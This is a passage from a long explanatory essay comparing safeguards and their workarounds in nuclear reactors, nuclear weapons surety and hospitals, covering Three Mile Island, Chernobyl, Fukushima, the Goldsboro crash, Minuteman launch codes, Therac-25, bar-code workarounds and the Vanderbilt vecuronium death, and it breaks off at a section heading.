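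Under one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, operators must put the reactor in hot shutdown immediately if they cannot meet a required condition and no listed remedy applies. They then have 36 hours to reach cold shutdown, in which the cooling water is below its normal boiling point. Someone must first recognise that the equipment no longer meets the condition. The operators then shut the reactor down by hand, using ordinary procedures, and no timer inserts the control rods automatically if they miss the deadline.

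| Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Trip settings, such as maximum power | Equipment, if technicians have set and tested it correctly |
| Safety limits, such as maximum coolant pressure | Usually a trip before the reactor reaches the limit. After a breach, operators must keep the reactor shut down |
| Limiting conditions for safety equipment | Operators, who must notice the problem, track the time and shut down |
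| Schedules for tests and inspections | Technicians and their managers |

After a reactor breaches a safety limit, the company may not restart it without formal permission from the NRC, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013). This is a strong policy, but still a policy, enforced through inspectors, fines and the threat of losing a licence. Ciappa is right that such policies cannot replace containment, but the reverse is also true, and American law requires both.

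Shutting down is not always the safer choice. The NRC compared the risk of shutting down a reactor whose safety equipment had failed with the risk of keeping it running. Its data included 39 losses of feedwater, the main water supply, in 66 years of plant operation. The backup cooling systems failed about 4 of every 1,000 times they were called on. The result depended largely on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the feedwater, because the plant would then need the equipment that had already failed. Federal rules also let a senior operator approve a departure from the technical specifications in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously provide it.

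The design criteria are rules too, and the regulator can relax them. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting companies deviate from the criteria without applying for exemptions. It would also remove the specific requirement to analyse accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops. The NRC's chairman said the change strips out "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). He expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

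*Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate set of rules, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026, that companies can already choose to follow instead. Under the *Design and Analysis Requirements* in those rules (eCFR), a plant must meet the safety criteria through a combination of design features, human actions and management programmes, so policy explicitly counts as part of the protection.

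### Three accidents, barrier by barrier

The three best-known reactor accidents defeated different barriers.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Worked automatically | Made the power surge worse | Worked automatically |
| Emergency cooling | Started, then operators reduced it | Operators had switched it off | Failed after a flood cut the power |
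| Fuel and cladding | About half the core melted | Explosion destroyed the core | Three cores melted |
| Vessel and pipes | Water escaped through a valve, but the vessel held | Burst | Failed in three reactors |
| Containment | Largely held | No full containment | Leaked |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the feedwater pumps stopped, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve then stuck open, but the control-room indicator showed the command sent to the valve, not its position, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. One gauge suggested that there was too much water in the system, and the operators had learned in training never to let it fill completely, so they cut the flow. Water continued to escape for more than two hours.

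The operators were therefore using an override that the design gave them, and their reason made sense given the information they had. If they had not used it, the pumps would probably have kept the core covered. Maintenance staff had also left valves closed on the backup feedwater supply, which violated the technical specifications, and nobody noticed for the first eight minutes. This probably made little difference to the damage, but it was a failure of a limit that depends on people. The containment survived a hydrogen burn inside it. Some radioactive gas escaped, mostly through a neighbouring building that had received water from the containment, and estimated doses to the public were small.

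At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had disabled the emergency cooling, blocked some automatic shutdown signals and withdrawn nearly all the control rods. At low power, more boiling in this type of reactor strengthened the chain reaction, which is the opposite of the feedback that the American criteria require. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to enter the core, but their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds.

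Early accounts of the Chernobyl accident mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted much of the blame to the design of the core and the control rods, and gave less weight to the disabled protections. Keeping every automatic shutdown trip connected might not have saved the reactor, because its shutdown system could itself cause a power surge. Strong compartments enclosed some of the pipework, but the core had only an ordinary industrial hall above it. The reactor released radioactive material for about ten days.

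At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded the site, which the plant's operator had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. The water disabled generators, switchboards and batteries together, many of them in basements. Decay heat then boiled away the cooling water, and the containments were subjected to a total loss of cooling, which their designers had not planned for. In 2008 the operator's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the operator had not yet strengthened the plant against one.

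A fail-safe feature may have made matters worse at one of the reactors. Its cooling system could run for hours without pumps, but the valves closed automatically if a pipe seemed to have burst, to keep radioactive steam inside. Investigators concluded that the loss of battery power had probably triggered this response, which was dangerous because the reactor had no other cooling. Two other reactors at the site, already shut down for inspection, avoided melting because one air-cooled generator, on higher ground than most of the others, could still supply them with electricity.

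## How are nuclear weapons kept from being used without authority?

A nuclear weapon must detonate whenever the president orders it to, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook. The two requirements conflict because an extra lock, or an extra person who has to agree, makes an unwanted detonation less likely but could also stop a real order from being carried out. Reactor designers can err towards shutting down because an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. Military planners can't err towards not detonating in the same way, because they fear that an enemy might attack if it doubted the weapons would work.

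In the first atomic bombs, crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives that compress it. The bomb was physically incapable of a nuclear explosion until they put the two together, which took time. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside the weapon, which made it easier to maintain and quicker to use (Donnell, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, 2011). Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, studied the consequences in 1959. Its report called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because weapons that had to be ready for war could not also be perfectly safe (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014).

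### The four surety standards

*Surety* is the official word for safety, security and control together. The instruction now in force is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as DoDI 3150.02. It calls for measures to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion if it is in an accident or incident, or if a crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
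3. prevent any of those steps from happening inadvertently, both in normal conditions and in credible accidents;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps.

(To pre-arm a weapon is to set it up so that arming, launching or releasing it starts the sequence that ends in a detonation.)

The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The older fourth standard asked only for adequate security. The new one reflects that an intruder may no longer need to get near a weapon. The United States is replacing many of the systems through which a president would receive warnings and send orders. Some estimates put their number at 250, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense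 Primer* (2026), and the new ones rely more on digital technology. The instruction therefore also covers software, computer networks and the companies that supply parts. The United States has separately committed to keeping humans in control of any decision to use the weapons.

The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their own detailed rules, and the old rules apply until then.

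### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber patrolling with live weapons on board broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out.

As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out safety pins that the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit. The first bomb then behaved as if someone had dropped it on purpose. Its internal power came on, its pressure switches and timer operated, and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, it produced a firing signal. Only one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that Sandia's engineers, in an internal film, mention about 30 incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated by accident.

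The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the sequence stopped earlier. But the impact turned its safety switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive. The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, later concluded that one simple, vulnerable switch had prevented a catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

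Three years before the crash, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, partly because a weapon had four separate control mechanisms. At Goldsboro a single event operated nearly all the safeguards, so they were much less independent than the count suggested. Most of them checked whether the bomb was falling, and they correctly detected that it was, whereas the Airbus's sensors at Warsaw failed to register that the aircraft had landed. But a fall is poor evidence that anyone intends to use the bomb. Donnell likewise concludes that a deliberate drop and an accidental one create essentially the same environment, so the weapon needed some other sign of human intent.

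### Strong links and weak links

Later accidents strengthened the case for a redesign. In 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. Engineers had assumed that an accident would disable a weapon by breaking its soldered joints or causing a short circuit. Tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity to the circuits that charge the weapon. In response, Sandia developed three design principles, starting in the late 1960s.

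*Isolation* means putting the parts needed for a detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. The weapon must still work when the president orders its use, so the barrier needs a way to let energy in. Each entrance has a *strong link*, a switch built to survive crashes and fire without closing.

*Incompatibility* means that a strong link closes only in response to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. This *unique signal* is a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and any other pattern locks the link in its safe position. Modern weapons must have two independent strong links with different patterns. One pattern conveys human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other usually comes from a device that senses whether the weapon is following its expected flight path.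 If a bomb fell out of a disintegrating aircraft, the device might produce the second pattern, but nobody would have entered the first.

*Inoperability* deals with accidents so severe that no barrier would survive them. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently at a fairly low level of heat or other stress. In a fuel fire, the weak link fails while the barrier and the strong links still hold, so by the time the strong links give way, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear yield. Designers try to place the two kinds of link side by side so that both go through the same fire. A weapon whose weak link has failed is fail-safe in the strictest sense, because it would have to be rebuilt to work again.

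The handbook gives numerical limits for all American nuclear weapons:

| Situation | Event | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| An accident, before the weapon receives its enabling signals | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per accident |
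| The high explosive goes off at a single point | Nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million |

If a country has 10,000 weapons and each lasts ten years, the limit for normal conditions allows a chance of about 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵ that any of them detonates prematurely in that decade, or one in a million per year. In accidents, a single strong link that wrongly let energy through one time in 1,000 would not meet the limit. Two such links that fail independently would both let energy through in one accident in a million, which just meets it.

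Nobody can confirm such figures from experience. Donnell counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But if each accident had carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of no nuclear explosion in all 32 would still have been 0.98³² ≈ 0.52. Donnell holds that testing can't confirm the figures either, because no number of destructive tests could represent every possible accident. Designers instead rely on basic physical properties, such as a material's melting point, so they do not have to predict exactly what the accident will be.

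As in aviation, the limits leave out sabotage, and the handbook publishes no equivalent figure for it.

Older weapons took decades to meet newer safety criteria. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. Officials responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, published by the National Security Archive (2022). An expert panel reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that many older weapons still fell short of then-current design criteria, and that the military had given priority to explosive power, range and the production of new weapons. The handbook now states that all American warheads meet the numerical limits, though some lack particular safety features because of trade-offs with performance.

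### Codes, pairs and screening

A unique signal protects against accidents because natural events are unlikely to reproduce it, but stopping unauthorized people requires something they do not know. By 1961 the United States had placed nuclear weapons in allied countries and was about to train allied forces to use them. A Sandia report that October recommended coded controls and a rule that no one have access to a weapon alone.

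The coded control became the *permissive action link* (PAL), a device in or attached to a weapon that blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based and submarine missiles need a code from outside to launch, and bomber crews need one to pre-arm their weapons. Some weapons can also disable themselves when they detect tampering, and some have a system that lets people disable them.

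The code checks are gates, but the hardware differs between weapons. The Navy long had local commanders keep a removable part of its shipboard weapons until the decision to fire. Stevens reports that this arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have slowed their use.

The *two-person rule* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed screening and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The screening covers background, medical fitness and professional qualifications, and supervisors continue to evaluate people afterwards. Staff with access to information about how to bypass a weapon's protections may not serve in a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

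These rules depend on people following them. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one American base to another, and they sat unguarded for hours. In 2014 it found that missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and it eventually decertified 92 of them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Neither case involved an attempt to use a weapon. But the Air Force relied partly on those exams to judge whether officers were fit for the job, so some of its evidence was false.

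### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A code protects a weapon only from people who do not know the code. Minuteman is a land-based missile that crews fire from underground control centres. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that from 1962 to 1977 the Air Force kept the missiles' eight-digit launch codes set to 00000000 because it worried more about delays than about unauthorised launches. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

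Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. Under a 1973 technical manual, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. A crew member turned a switch to unlock the missiles, and then the crew turned their launch keys. The 1978 checklist did include a step for entering an unlock code.

According to its official 1977 history, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, made the change because it wanted to save money by using fewer crews and planned to let one crew member sleep during a shift. (Blair says that crews had been doing this all along, in breach of the two-person rule.) To make up for having only one person awake, the command removed the enabling code from the control centres, so that crews would receive it only in the launch order.

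The manual and the checklist fit Blair's account well, and the denial, as he and Nextgov quote it, does not explain them. But where the code was kept matters more than its digits. According to the command's own history, the 1977 change was meant to remove the control centre's "independent launch capability". Before then, therefore, two crew members acting together already had the code they needed, and a random number on the same panel would have stopped them no better than eight zeros. After the change, the code came from outside the control centre.

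### Is unauthorised launch "structurally impossible"?

All four standards begin with the word "prevent", which the glossary of the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines as minimising the possibility of an unwanted event. The glossary adds that the word "does not imply absolute assurance that the event will not occur". Ciappa makes a stronger claim, that designers have made unauthorised launch impossible, "not merely unlikely".

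The safeguards on nuclear weapons, officially called *positive measures*, include design features, coded controls, safety rules, procedures and physical security. According to a chapter of an older Department of Defense manual, *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996), they "do not provide absolute assurance against an accident or unauthorized act" but give acceptable assurance for continued operation. Another chapter, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), describes permissive action links (PALs) as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts.

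A thief without the code has to defeat the equipment that blocks arming, and that delay gives armed guards time to take the weapon back. The security standard requires guards to deny unauthorised access and, if that fails, to take any action necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. How long the equipment alone would delay a thief is not public, and there are good reasons to keep it secret.

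Reviewers have also found flaws in the hardware. A safety review of one version of the Polaris submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have launched it without authority, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In the 1980s, Stevens formally objected to the Army's plan for its Pershing II missile because he thought an unauthorised launch was possible. A coded device then solved the problem.

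Ciappa is right in a narrower sense, because a crew without the code cannot launch or arm a weapon with a modern coded lock just by deciding to. This is a far stronger barrier than anything that stops an airline captain at departure. The public record contains no unauthorised launch of an American nuclear weapon. Locks, guards, screening, inspections and probably some luck all contributed to that record, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

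### The right person and the right decision

None of this equipment tests whether an order is wise. The codes show that it came from the president, which engineers call *authentication*.

If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, who would describe the attack and the options. A military aide always stays near the president with the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. To give an order, the president would prove his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The military would then send separate codes to the launch crews. Authentication depends on a person keeping the card safe. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish, according to the Federation of American Scientists'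 *All the King's Weapons*.

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, even though at least two people must be present when anyone handles one. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president. Officers must follow an order only if it is legal, and an order for a launch that broke the laws of war would be illegal. But the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. This check depends on officers' judgement, and the president can choose not to ask for advice.

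This arrangement, known as *sole authority*, dates back to a 1948 policy. Its defenders argue that requiring anyone else's consent could make retaliation impossible because there is so little time. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in half that time, so some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Defenders also argue that a president can choose not to launch promptly, and that no president today would be likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

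Critics reply that such haste is dangerous, because the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. They also doubt that every president will be sober, healthy and rational throughout a term, and many think it is undemocratic for one person to hold so much power. In one recent poll, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority.

The president is formally free to wait, but the system may favor launching early. Blair (2014) reports that General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first enemy warhead arrived. If Butler is right, the controls that stop a crew from acting alone are part of a larger system that makes it hard for the president to hold back.

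Most critics accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during an actual nuclear attack. The two sides differ most over first use, where the president might have days to decide. Some members of Congress have proposed the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which would require Congress to declare war before a first strike. Another bill would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order to use a nuclear weapon without such a declaration. A rule limited to first use would not slow retaliation, but an opponent might take threats to strike first less seriously if Congress had to approve the strike.

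## What stops a wrong drug or a wrong operation, and when do clinicians go round it?

Many of the most dangerous acts in a hospital are also treatments. A drug that paralyses the muscles helps a surgeon operate on a patient connected to a breathing machine, but it kills a patient who is breathing unaided. Hospitals therefore face much the same problem as the designers of nuclear weapons, who have to block the wrong use without blocking the right one. But hospitals face it many times a day, so staff get far more practice at going round the safeguards. Patients can also be harmed both when a safeguard lets a wrong treatment through and when it blocks a right one.

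### Ranking the safeguards

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, ranks safeguards by effectiveness (ISMP, 2022). The most effective measures remove a hazard by "designing out" the chance of error, but they are often complicated to introduce. The middle group makes errors less likely or less harmful but may need regular upkeep. Attempts to improve human performance are the least effective, but they are quick and easy, and hospitals often rely on them.

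The strongest type of safeguard is the *forcing function*, a design feature that makes the wrong action impossible or the right step unavoidable. On an anaesthetic machine, the holder for an oxygen cylinder has pins that match holes drilled only in oxygen cylinders, so nobody can fit a nitrous oxide cylinder there without breaking the pins. More recently, manufacturers have begun selling feeding tubes with a fitting that does not connect to intravenous lines. Nurses used to connect the two by mistake because both had the same fitting, and liquid food can kill a patient if it enters a vein.

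Packaging can also prevent a wrong injection. The cancer drug vincristine is safe enough in a vein but nearly always fatal in the spinal fluid, where doctors inject other cancer drugs. Some doctors have picked up the vincristine syringe by mistake, despite its warning label. If the pharmacy supplies vincristine in a small infusion bag instead, a doctor is very unlikely to connect it to a spinal needle.

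| Safeguard | Hospital example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | A feeding tube that does not fit an intravenous line | An adapter, or old stock |
| Automation | A scanner that compares a drug's bar code with the patient's order | A wrong order, a broken scanner, or a nurse who does not scan |
| Checklist | A team that confirms aloud which knee to operate on | Ticking the boxes without checking |
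| Training or policy | A rule to read every label before injecting | Haste, tiredness or forgetting |

Experts agree more about which types of safeguard are strongest and weakest than about those in the middle. ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies* places automation just below forcing functions, and checklists and double checks together two steps further down. It puts punishment last and marks it "no value". The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* rates both software changes and checklists as intermediate, and double checks as weaker. These rankings describe how well a type of safeguard tends to work, so a bad example of a strong type can still do worse than a good example of a weak one. Partly for this reason, ECRI's *Implement high-leverage and layered risk reduction strategies using ISMP's hierarchy of effectiveness*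 recommends combining several types.

### Permission in advance

Medicine also relies on certificates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, approves a drug for sale once the manufacturer has shown, usually through clinical trials, that it works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This keeps most untested drugs out of pharmacies. But once a drug is on sale, doctors may legally prescribe it for other uses, and approval doesn't establish that the drug suits a particular patient. The FDA requires clinical evidence for the riskiest medical devices, but it lets many others, including most that contain AI, onto the market because they are similar enough to a device already on sale.

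A medical licence allows a doctor to practise medicine in general, but the doctor also needs *clinical privileges* from each hospital, which list the procedures they may perform there. A committee looks at the doctor's training and record, and reviews the list every few years. Staff can refuse to schedule an operation that is not on the list, but once surgery begins, nothing physically stops the surgeon from performing an unlisted procedure.

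Hospitals control who may perform a procedure by granting privileges, which are mostly a certificate with some human checks around it, like an airline captain's licence. A locked drug cabinet is a gate, because it opens only for an approved order. Ciappa cites hospitals' control over procedures and over restricted drugs as if they were the same kind of constraint.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died of their injuries. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software remains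 incomplete.

The machine could treat patients in two ways. For tumours near the surface, it used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, producing X-rays that a filter then evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, it hit the patient directly.

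AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the computer did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, reusing some of the older code. In its safety analysis, AECL largely assumed that the software contained no errors, because it had tested the software and because software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no apparent basis.

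In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time the software failed to register the correction fully. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing to the operator, and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. She was used to harmless interruptions and could continue by pressing one key, so she did. The beam hit the patient a second time as he was trying to get off the table. He had received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose, and he died five months later.

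AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use. A few weeks later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised typing the correction until they were fast enough to trigger the malfunction at will.

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable's position, and any value other than zero meant that it did. On each pass, the program added one to the number instead of setting it to one. The number could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. Testers were very unlikely to find this flaw. An operator happened to press a button during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full strength with no target in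 place.

The older Therac-20 provides a comparison close to an experiment, because it contained the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler but had hardware interlocks that limited the consequences, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. At a teaching clinic in Chicago, students who entered data in unusual ways kept blowing the machine's fuses, and nobody realised why until after the Texas accidents. The interlocks protected patients from the error but also hid it, which may have encouraged AECL to trust the code.

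AECL's early responses addressed one suspected cause at a time. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, it blamed a small switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its modification had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. After Tyler, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape down the contacts so that nobody could make quick corrections. Under pressure from the FDA and the hospitals, it eventually added a hardware circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high. Leveson and Turner describe this as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit measures the radiation itself, so it doesn't depend on identifying the fault.

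Leveson and Turner note that most software accidents come from requirements that left something out, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude the same about aircraft. The Therac-25 is not typical in this respect. But a physical limit would help with both kinds of accident, provided that it is independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

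### A checklist before the first cut

To prevent a wrong operation, hospitals mainly use policies such as marking the site in ink and reading through a checklist. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms who the patient is, what the operation is and where on the body it will take place, and later counts the sponges and instruments. No connector or circuit prevents a surgeon from operating on the wrong knee, so the operation can go ahead even if the team skips the checklist.

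*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports the first large test. It followed 3,733 patients in eight hospitals around the world before they introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications in hospital from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, or about 7 fewer deaths and 40 fewer patients with complications for every 1,000 operated on.

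In Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, deaths and complications barely changed after hospitals adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range for deaths ran from a reduction of about 20 per cent to a small increase. The checklist may therefore have helped a little in Ontario, but it is very unlikely to have nearly halved deaths.

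Neither study was randomised, so other changes could have affected either result. The eight hospitals had joined a research programme and knew that observers were collecting data, and several were in poorer countries where more patients were already dying. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time, but Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on medical error, suggested in an editorial that many of their teams had not really used it. This is plausible but hard to prove, since a ticked form looks the same whether or not anyone did the checks. Supporters of checklists could also explain away any disappointing result in this way. For a hospital deciding what to rely on, it makes little practical difference whether a checklist fails because it doesn't work or because busy people don't use it properly.

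### Scanning drugs at the bedside

Bar-code systems check a drug just before a nurse gives it. The nurse scans the package and then the patient's wristband. The computer compares both with the doctor's order and shows an alert if something does not match. The share of American hospitals that scan at the bedside rose from 1.5 per cent in 2002 to 92.6 per cent in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

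Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, had observers watch nurses give 14,041 doses at one teaching hospital that was introducing bar-code scanning ward by ward. Leaving aside doses given too early or too late, nurses made errors with 11.5 per cent of doses on wards without scanning and 6.8 per cent on wards with it. Errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent of doses. Timing errors also became less common, but potentially harmful timing errors did not decrease significantly.

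The same study reviewed 3,082 orders for mistakes made in copying them onto the list that nurses work from. The error rate was 6.1 per cent on wards without the new system and zero on wards with it. The new system transferred orders electronically, so nobody had to copy them. In ISMP's terms, the hospital had designed out the copying error, whereas the scanner only checked for the wrong drug and still missed many mistakes. The study covered one hospital and did not assign wards at random, but a drop to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

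Nurses can also go round the scanner. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, using observations, interviews, meetings and computer logs from across five hospitals. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' wristband codes on a doorframe, a clipboard or a belt ring, and scanned those instead of the patient. Others scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets that might have been different, or left the computer in the corridor, where they could not see its alerts. Some muted the alarm so that patients could sleep.

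The systems also had official overrides, which let nurses give a drug without a matching scan if they entered a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3 per cent of about 308,000 doses and the patient check 4.2 per cent of the time. The recorded reasons suggest little recklessness. For more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, nurses wrote only that the code would not scan, and for another 16 per cent that it was damaged or missing. About 60 per cent of the patient overrides involved a wristband that was absent or unreadable, sometimes because a patient had chewed it. Dead batteries and broken equipment accounted for most of the rest.

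An override leaves a record, but if a nurse scans a copied wristband on a doorframe, the log shows a match. A hospital that forbids overrides without fixing its scanners could therefore see its figures improve while its patients become less safe. Vendors changed their hardware and software in response to some of these findings, but the problem has lasted. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that a poor fit with clinical work undermined the benefits of barcode systems. ECRI included bar-code workarounds among its ten main patient-safety concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

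### The override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an automated dispensing cabinet, whose locked drawers normally open only for drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient. A pharmacist had already approved the order, but Vaught typed "VE" and found nothing because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam.

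Vaught then switched to the override, which hospitals provide so that nurses can get drugs in an emergency without waiting for a pharmacist. This gave her access to many more drugs. She typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed a warning on the cabinet's screen and another on the cap of the vial. She had to mix the drug from powder, although Versed comes as a liquid. The scanning department had no bar-code reader, so nothing compared the vial with the order. She gave the injection and left. The patient stopped breathing and died the next day.

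A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had admitted the mistake immediately. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored one warning after another. Her defence was that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day at the time, because a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets. Both accounts can be true, because if staff have to override a cabinet to get routine supplies, they stop seeing overrides as exceptional and click through the warnings out of habit. The Therac-25's operators had learned to press "proceed" in the same way.

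The override's design made this worse. The cabinet had no way to detect that a sedative before a scan was not an emergency, and it did not require a second person to agree. Typing two letters was enough to bring up a drug that can kill within minutes. ISMP has since urged hospitals to require at least five letters, which would have separated "Verse" from "vecur". Hospitals can also keep paralysing drugs in sealed emergency kits and shorten the list of drugs that nurses can obtain by override. These changes would protect patients if another tired nurse made a similar mistake, but convicting a nurse probably would not.

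### What happens when the override is hard to use?

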